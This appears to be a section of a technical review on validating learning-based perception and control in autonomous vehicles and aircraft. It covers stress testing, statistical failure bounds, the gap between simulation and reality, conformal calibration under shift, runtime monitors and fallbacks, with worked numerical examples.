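Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 scenarios with Apollo, an open-source driving program that uses neural networks to detect obstacles in laser data. About 2% broke the requirement. The failures did not follow a simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed. Because VerifAI drew the scenarios at random, the 2% estimates a failure rate, but only for pedestrians who behave as the scenario program specifies. They chose that program's three timings and distances to suit the equipment on a test track rather than to match how people cross roads.

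Language models can now write such programs. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add a threat to an ordinary traffic scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The model draws on traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of accident. A second program then adjusts the surrounding vehicles to block the test car's view and its escape routes. Averaged over three driving models, 82% of the resulting scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 75% for the best of five earlier methods and 40–49% for the others. A method with a high collision rate finds crashes efficiently, but some of those crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver.

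The number of generated tests is also poor evidence of thoroughness. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a set of tests provides little assurance without an argument that it is adequate. Activating a larger share of a network's neurons, one proposed measure of adequacy, doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. The paper recommends measuring coverage of known hazards and testing near the limits of perception contracts and of the states already proved safe.

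### Finding the most likely failure

Some failures are possible with any controller, such as a collision with an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable failure instead of the lowest margin.

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a series of decisions. At each time step, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a manoeuvre by another pilot, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. At the end of the run, it gets a bonus if the system has failed, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance in the run. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run earns the highest total, provided the bonus is large enough. The program needs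 no access to the system's inner workings. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to output how likely each disturbance was and whether a failure occurred.

Suppose a drone crashes after either one gust, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or three independent position errors, which each have a probability of 1 in 20. The gust scores ln 0.001 = −6.9 and the three errors score 3 × ln 0.05 = −9.0. The program ranks the gust higher because it is eight times as likely.

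Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions. They started from 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether no such collision was possible or the search had missed it. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react to the first advisory. In others, the pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, which pilots rarely do.

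The 18% is the success rate of the search and a poor measure of how often ACAS X fails. One of the failing runs had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can use such densities to rank the failures, but not to work out how often any of them will happen.

Adaptive stress testing can also compare two versions of a system by searching for likely disturbances that make the new version fail but not the old one. This suits software that changes often. Researchers later used the method on the image-based aircraft controller from the first section.

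Sitorus and colleagues extend this approach to ships. They train a network to steer several vessels so as to provoke a collision with a ship that has an avoidance system. Companies often supply parts of the simulation without revealing how they work, so the network can't see the full state and keeps a memory of earlier observations to compensate. Its reward discourages abrupt turns, which would make the vessels' behaviour implausible. The trained network still worked when they replaced the avoidance system with another version, so testers don't have to retrain the network after every update.

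### How many failure-free runs are enough?

To estimate a failure rate, the tester draws scenarios at random with the probabilities they have in service. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

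For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failure-free runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, the tester needs about three million failure-free runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, that is 25,000 hours of driving, or about a day on 1,000 computers that simulate in real time.

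A few failures raise the bound but don't make it useless:

| Failures in n runs | Upper 95% bound | Runs needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand, since adding runs until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

The same rule shows why road tests alone are not enough. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 150 million kilometres, a car would have to drive about 450 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, also put the distance at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and add that a software change can require new evidence.

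The bound depends on the mix of scenarios. Lee and colleagues reproduce failure rates that other researchers measured for ACAS X and for TCAS, the older system it replaces:

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | Near mid-air collisions, TCAS | Near mid-air collisions, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% |

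The rate for the same system, ACAS X, is over 100 times as high in the third set as in the first. With millions of encounters the statistical error is tiny, so the difference must come from the encounters. The comparison between the two systems is more stable, because ACAS X has the lower rate in all three sets.

### Importance sampling

Most random runs of a good system are uneventful. Importance sampling saves computing time by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. To correct for this, it weights each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

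Suppose 1% of trips take place in low sun, and a car fails on 10% of these trips and never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who doesn't know this can spend 10,000 runs in two ways:

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in low sun | 1% | 50% |
| Expected failures | 10 | 500 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 |
| Estimated failure rate | 10/10,000 = 0.1% | 500 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.1% |
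| Typical error of the estimate | 32% | 4.4% |

Ordinary sampling would need about 53 times as many runs to give an equally precise estimate. The difference is this large because the tester guessed correctly that low sun is dangerous.

A wrong guess about where failures occur can distort the estimate. Suppose the car also fails on one in 10,000 trips in normal light, which raises the true failure rate by about a tenth. If the tester puts 99% of the runs in low sun, only 100 runs are in normal light, and there is a 99% chance that none of them fails. The estimate then leaves out these failures. If one of the 100 does fail, its weight is 0.99/0.01 = 99, and that run multiplies the estimate by about ten.

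Lee and colleagues note that engineers have used importance sampling to speed up the search for rare events, but they consider it weak in runs with many steps because it doesn't exploit the order in which disturbances happen. The weights also become a problem in long runs, since the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If a test makes a disturbance twice as likely at each of 20 steps, a run in which it happens every time has a weight of about one in a million. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using adaptive stress testing to help choose which disturbances to make more common.

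### Do simulated failures happen on a track?

All these figures describe the simulated system. Three million simulated runs without a failure provide no evidence about a type of failure that the simulator can't produce.

Fremont and colleagues ran seven of their pedestrian scenarios on a closed track in California, using a real car running Apollo and a dummy on a motor-driven platform. They had built the simulated junction from laser scans and photographs of the test site.

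| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Runs on the track | Runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

If the 23 runs were independent, chance would produce such a clear difference less than 1% of the time. One of the five violations was a collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, planning was the likely cause, because the car kept switching between giving way and going first.

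The simulation was much less reliable for single runs. One scenario had a closest distance of 4.8 metres in simulation and anything from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, so Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with their actual timings. The real paths still differed from the simulated ones about four to six times as much as repeated simulations differed from each other. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

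The test also took eight people half a day to prepare and another half-day to complete about 25 runs. Because testing takes this much work, simulation is valuable for choosing what to test, but a tester should include some scenarios that simulation predicts to be safe. One violation in 15 runs of such scenarios is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 28%.

Liu and colleagues also ran tests with a real vehicle and surveyed human drivers. They report that both confirmed the generated scenarios were plausible and dangerous. A plausible scenario can still end differently on a road, so these results don't show how many of the simulated collisions would happen there.

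Engineers can also use a simulator to find where a real test of a dangerous manoeuvre is least risky. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for a car that spins from reverse into forward driving. The real car reversed at about 6 metres per second, in a region where the simulator predicted it could complete the spin. Comparing the real runs with 98 simulated ones revealed a defect that neither dataset showed alone.

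### Errors in both directions

A simulator can be too kind, which gives false confidence, or too harsh, which sends engineers after faults that don't exist. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both in one experiment. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, using either an end-to-end camera network or a conventional system that detected obstacles by laser. They repeated the runs in three artificial settings:

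- In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data are simulated.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the real car moves and uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into the data.

The table gives the number of failed runs:

| System and track | Real | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
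|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, easy obstacles | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera network, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser system, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Laser system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The camera network was trained on real images, which may be why it failed with simulated ones on the hard track. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator instead missed real failures, probably because its scenery did not reproduce the change that caused them.

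For the laser system, the researchers could isolate the cause by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, as did all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from perception. The simulator had hidden them because its laser data were too clean. The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. It travelled 30% too far for the same throttle commands and turned left much too tightly, but these errors affected the outcome less than the sensor data did.

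Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row, and for the laser system the collisions also happened in the same place. There were few runs, and the test car is a toy compared with a road car, so the agreement may be weaker on a road. Mixed reality also loses much of simulation's speed, since a physical car has to drive every run.

### Road users and scenes from recordings

In many simulators, other road users follow a script, a fixed rule or a recording. The vehicles that Liu and colleagues rearrange to create danger follow their paths whatever the test car does, like the replayed traffic in the open-loop tests described earlier. Some of the collisions might not happen if people were driving those vehicles.

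Models learned from recorded data can make simulated behaviour more realistic. Lee and colleagues took their encounters from a statistical model built on radar data from all US airspace. The model gives typical speeds, turns and climbs and their probabilities. Such a model is well suited to estimating failure rates, but its estimates are less certain for the rarest manoeuvres because few of them appear in the data.

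Simulators can also learn a real street's appearance from a car's recordings and rebuild it. The images are closer to a real camera's, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues still class them as synthetic. Gao and colleagues' tests in three such simulators showed that realistic images alone don't make results agree.

One precaution is to repeat failing tests in more than one simulator, which removes failures caused by a single simulator's quirks. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each failing test several times in each simulator, because the same test can pass once and fail the next time, and keeps it only if the share of failures exceeds a set threshold. The method can't find a failure that every simulator misses, and it may discard a real one that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

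Another approach is to rely on comparisons instead of absolute scores. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark in the CARLA simulator, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place with the same traffic. A drop in score from the ordinary route to the unusual one then shows the effect of the one thing that changed. *Fail2Drive* does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

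There is still little evidence on which differences between simulation and reality matter. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how closely simulated images resemble real ones can't show whether the car would have passed or failed the same tests on a road.

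## Does the evidence still hold after deployment?

Even a test on a real road covers only one version of a system, in the conditions of that test. After release, the weather, the traffic and the software can all change. A failure rate or error bound from testing may then no longer apply, even if nothing in the vehicle has broken.

### Why guarantees lapse

The most familiar reason that evidence stops holding after deployment is a change in conditions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that then encounters people in winter clothes. Retraining is another reason, because a retrained network makes different errors and measurements of the old network don't apply to it.

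A new controller can also invalidate an error bound by taking the vehicle into states that were rare in the calibration data. Suppose a bound on the perception error holds for 95% of images from gentle turns and 45% from sharp ones. If 90% of the calibration images come from gentle turns, the bound holds for 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of them. If a new controller turns sharply so often that half the images come from sharp turns, the bound holds for only 70%.

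Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on recordings of a real robot arm. A network predicted the next camera image, in compressed form, from the current images and the arm's movement. Conformal prediction then set an error bound that should hold 90% of the time. Mittal and Gupta drew the calibration samples increasingly from small movements and the test samples from large ones:

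| Strength of the shift | Bound holds, ordinary calibration | Bound holds, reweighted calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% |

The reweighted version weights each calibration sample by how often its movement occurs in the test divided by how often that movement occurs in calibration. This restores the guarantee but uses the data less efficiently. At the strongest shift, 500 weighted samples were only as informative as about 73 unweighted ones. The experiment resampled 192 recorded movements, all of which could appear in calibration. Weighting cannot make up for a movement that never appears there. In a closed loop, a new controller also changes how often the system visits each state, so the weights have to account for that too.

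Engineers who adjust a controller in several rounds face this problem in every round. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin to the previous round's bound to cover the effect of the latest change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that other road users react to the new controller, which makes the problem harder. For example, if a more cautious car leaves larger gaps, other drivers may cut in more often, and old data on their behaviour will be out of date.

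### Validating a model in a second environment

Peper and colleagues propose a way to find out whether a safety calculation from one environment also applies in another. It uses an interval Markov model, which gives each event a range of probabilities, and has three steps:

1. Abstraction: divide the states into tiles, record the network's estimates in each tile, and compute a range for the probability of each estimate. The ranges should contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α.
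2. Verification: use a model checker to find the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that these ranges allow. This is 1 − β.
3. Validation: collect runs in the new environment and compute the chance, 1 − γ, that its probabilities lie within the same ranges.

The third step treats the new environment's probabilities as unknown, with all values equally likely at first. Suppose that, in the model, the network's estimate is correct for 77–94% of images in one tile. If the network is correct in 45 of 50 new images from that tile, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is in that range. If it is correct in 35 of 50, the chance is 11%. With only two new images, both correct, the chance is 37%, because two images provide little evidence about the true rate.

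The result combines an inner and an outer probability. The inner probability, 1 − β, is the minimum share of runs that meet the requirement if the environment fits the model. The outer probability, 1 − γ, is the chance that the environment fits. If the inner probability is 99% and the outer one is 70%, there is a 30% chance that the 99% doesn't apply and the failure rate is unknown. The next run is therefore guaranteed only a 0.7 × 99% ≈ 69% chance of meeting the requirement. Widening the ranges in the first step makes a new environment more likely to fit the model but lowers the inner probability.

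In the mountain-car test, with noise added to the images, Peper and colleagues divided position and speed into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images for each tile. The resulting model had about 23,000 transitions and took five minutes to build. From two starting states, the car had at least a 99.91% probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps.

In both starting states, the car is close to the goal and already moving quickly towards it. Under the standard equations for this task, it arrives within four steps even if the controller applies full reverse throttle throughout. The 99.91% is therefore almost no evidence of whether perception is good enough. Peper and colleagues also validated the mountain-car model only on new data with the same image noise, so this test did not involve a second environment.

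Peper and colleagues did test changed environments in a simpler task without images, in which a simulated agent moves to within 2 units of a goal whose position it can only estimate. In four unchanged environments, the outer probability was between 65% and 78%, and every run succeeded. In ten environments where the estimates were off by a constant 2.45 to 3 units, the outer probability was zero, and between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs succeeded. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but they were easy to separate. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments fitted the model.

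The outer probabilities are also less reassuring than they look, because each is the median over all tiles. A median of 70% means that half of the tiles have at least a 70% chance of fitting, but the chance for the other half could be much lower. The guarantee requires all the tiles to fit at once, and for ten independent tiles at 70% each, the chance of that is about 3%. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little new data would otherwise dominate the result.

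### What a runtime monitor can check

Validation happens before deployment and needs the true states. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system while it operates and can trigger a safe response. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

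One monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain by comparing its position and orientation with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. Engineers can verify such simple rules thoroughly. But the domain also requires clear daylight, and the dataset has no weather records, so this monitor would accept an image taken in fog. The training data can also differ from the domain: only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the limits, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

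Another monitor measures the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each input image, and rejects images with values that were rare in training. If the accepted range for each measure leaves out 1% of the training images, the monitor rejects up to 4% of ordinary images. It can detect fog or a faulty camera, but probably not an unfamiliar kind of object in normal light. A learned input monitor might do better, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such monitors because they would need training, evidence and a design domain of their own.

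The third monitor rejects an image when the network's internal values differ from those recorded during correct detections, much like the runtime guard for the taxiing aircraft. This targets detection errors more directly than checking whether an image is unusual, since an unusual image may be harmless and the network can fail on a familiar one.

The network's confidence is the easiest signal to monitor, but it is unreliable. A classifier usually converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100%. With three classes, scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class 98%, even if the object belongs to none of them. Ferreira and colleagues describe alternatives, such as comparing several networks or running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. These take more computing time, which a moving vehicle may not have. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, several monitoring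 methods performed poorly even though they had done well in the papers that introduced them.

A monitor can also predict the state of the whole system. The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a system will break its requirement within a set number of steps, given all observations so far. It uses a Markov model learned from simulated runs in which the true state is known. The model's probabilities are given as ranges, and the monitor reports the highest risk that these ranges allow.

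### The monitor doesn't know the true state

Unlike a tester, a monitor in service can't compare each estimate with the truth. Suppose a vehicle is on the runway in 1% of landings, and the detector misses it 10% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. When the detector reports a clear runway, the chance that a vehicle is there is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.99), or 0.1%. If the detector might miss up to 60% of vehicles in the current light, a conservative monitor has to use 0.6%. Ten clear reports in a row make this chance much smaller if the errors are independent, but hardly change it if the vehicle's colour hides it in every image.

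The same difficulty affects monitors that check the assumptions of a proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the undersea vehicle from the Assured Autonomy programme, which follows a pipeline by sonar. The proof of its safety assumes, among other things, that

|true distance to the obstacle − estimated distance| ≤ ε.

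The vehicle can't measure the true distance, so a monitor can only estimate how likely the assumption is to hold, for example from how blurred the sonar image is. Some assumptions matter only some of the time. When the detector reports no obstacle, the controller doesn't use the distance, so an error in it is irrelevant. The confidences in separate assumptions can't simply be multiplied, because murky water may cause several errors at once. Ruchkin and colleagues add that when an assumption is violated, the proof no longer applies, but the vehicle may still be safe.

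An independent sensor can supply some of the missing ground truth. For example, a laser scanner can show that a camera network has estimated a car's distance incorrectly, but it is little help with questions of meaning, such as whether the lights on a school bus are flashing.

### Missed alarms and needless stops

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. In an invented example, a vehicle makes 100,000 trips, and perception fails dangerously on 100 of them. Every failure the monitor misses causes a crash. Every alarm makes the vehicle stop. Stopping prevents the crash a failure would have caused, but one stop in 500 causes a different crash, such as a rear-end collision.

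| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless stops | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40.3 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 999 | 12.2 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 21.2 |

Dario and colleagues call the three middle quantities safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The strict monitor misses the fewest failures but causes more crashes than the medium one, because failures are rare and 99% of its alarms are false. If only one stop in 10,000 caused a crash, the strict threshold would be best, with about two crashes. A developer can't choose the threshold without knowing how dangerous stopping is.

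Accuracy on a set of images is not enough to judge a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues recommend running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the accidents it prevents and measuring the time it adds.

### Allowing only actions that are safe for every possible state

Besides stopping, a system can respond to uncertainty by restricting the controller's choice of actions, as *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does with a shield. A shield is a table of the permitted actions in each state. It permits an action if the probability of failure within the next five steps stays below a limit λ, assuming the best possible choices after that action.

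The shield needs the state as input, so the network outputs a conformal set, which should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The controller may then take only the actions that the shield permits for every state in the set. If the set contains "left edge, pointing straight" and "right edge, pointing straight", going straight may be the only permitted action. If it contains "left edge, pointing left" and "right edge, pointing right", the aircraft may need to turn right in the first state and left in the second, so the controller has no permitted action.

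The test replaced the taxiing aircraft with a small simulated robot that had a camera. It divided the robot's position and heading into 15 classes and used 15% of the 5,500 images for calibration. A model checker then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and succeeding over up to 30 steps, for conformal sets at 95%, 99% and 99.5%.

The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that relies on a single estimate did. At the 95% level, it also made success more likely. At the two higher levels, the sets were larger and the robot often got stuck, so it succeeded less often than with the single-estimate shield. Some of the reduction in failures came from ending runs early.

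The guarantees are weak. For a system with perfect perception that never gets stuck, the paper proves that the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At the strictest limit tested, λ = 0.1, this bound is 96% for 30 steps. Lowering it to 1% would require a λ of about 0.0003. There is no such proof for imperfect perception. A 95% set is wrong for one image in 20, and if these errors were independent, only 21% of 30-step runs would have none.

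Even the single-step guarantee is not established, because the calibration images came from random positions and the shield changes where the robot goes. The paper suggests collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves this for later work.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* changes the estimate instead of the list of actions. The method inverts a perception contract M, which gives the allowed estimates for each true state, to get all the true states x that could have produced an estimate y:

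M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

Suppose that in fog the estimated distance to the car ahead can be up to 10 metres too long or 2 metres too short. An estimate of 40 metres then means a true distance between 30 and 42 metres. The corrected system passes the riskiest value, 30 metres, to the controller, which brakes earlier.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a Bayesian neural network to learn the inverse from 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. The pairs were recorded during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. The network's weights are random, so repeated runs on the same estimate give a range of possible states. The riskiest state in this range is the one closest to a collision, to leaving the lane or to an excessive heading error.

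The test combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, making 54 scenarios. With perfect perception the car was safe in all of them. With its real perception networks it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and the car took on average 2.8% longer in these than with perfect perception. The results varied by controller:

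| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Still unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Stanley | 15 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

According to the paper, all 12 remaining failures occurred because the true state was outside the inferred set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof of safety does not cover about one estimate in 11. All three controllers used the same perception networks, so the difference between them suggests that some tolerate such errors better or avoid the states that cause them.

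The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough to stop before an obstacle at 30 metres also stops the car before one at 40. The assumption fails for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane should steer right, but the same action takes a car near the right edge out of the lane. When the inferred set includes states near both edges, choosing the riskier one is a guess, whereas the conformal shield would detect that no action is safe for both.

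### When the fallback is itself unsafe

When no permitted action remains, or a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a fallback. Ferreira and colleagues report that most studies of monitors don't examine what happens after the alarm. The usual fallbacks are emergency braking and handing control to a person. Braking can be dangerous on a motorway, as can a handover when there is little time to react.

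If a false alarm makes a car travelling at 30 metres per second brake at 7 metres per second squared, the driver behind may take 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car covers 45 metres in that time, so it hits the first car if the gap between them was shorter than that. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would give the driver behind plenty of time, but the first car would then need 225 metres to stop, which is too far if the alarm was caused by a real pedestrian. The safe response therefore depends on the cause of the alarm, which a monitor of image brightness can't identify.

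A fallback may also depend on the component that has failed. To pull over, a car must find the side of the road, usually with the same cameras. The Simplex architecture, an older solution, switches from a complex controller to a simple one that has been proven safe. This works well if the simple controller has reliable measurements. Ferreira and colleagues note that a vision-based system often has no simple controller that works without learned perception.

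Stopping also takes time and space, so the alarm has to come early enough. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops both affect safety after a fault. It also cites designs that gradually reduce the system's functions as it approaches the limits of its domain. For example, a car could slow down as fog thickens instead of braking hard once visibility is gone.

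### What to check again after retraining

Images that trigger alarms are useful training data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common industrial practice of storing large numbers of images during operation, labelling them later and retraining the network. This should reduce errors over time, but a network that learns new classes can lose accuracy on old ones. Tests of the retrained network should therefore include conditions that the old version handled well. The developer also needs to keep some of the new images out of training, for calibration and testing.

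How much of the old evidence survives depends on what has changed:

| Evidence | New perception network | New controller | New weather or location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a perception contract keeps the system safe | still valid | repeat | still valid if the vehicle moves as modelled |
| Test that perception meets the contract | repeat | still valid for the states it covered | repeat |
| Conformal error bounds for whole runs | recalibrate | recalibrate | recalibrate |
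| Monitor of position and weather limits | update if the domain changes | update if the domain changes | update if the domain changes |
| Monitor of input images | refit if the training data changed | check the alarm rate | check the alarm rate |
| Monitor of the network's internal values | rebuild | check the alarm rate | check the alarm rate |
| Closed-loop failure rate | measure again | measure again | measure again |

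The internal monitor has to be rebuilt because its limits describe the old network's neurons. Dario and colleagues point out more generally that two networks for the same task fail on different images, so a monitor that predicts one network's errors may not predict the other's.

The table also shows an advantage of separating perception from control. When the perception network changes, the contract's proof still holds, so the developer can repeat the image test without repeating the proof. With an end-to-end network, each new version needs its full number of failure-free runs again unless there is some argument that the old results still apply.
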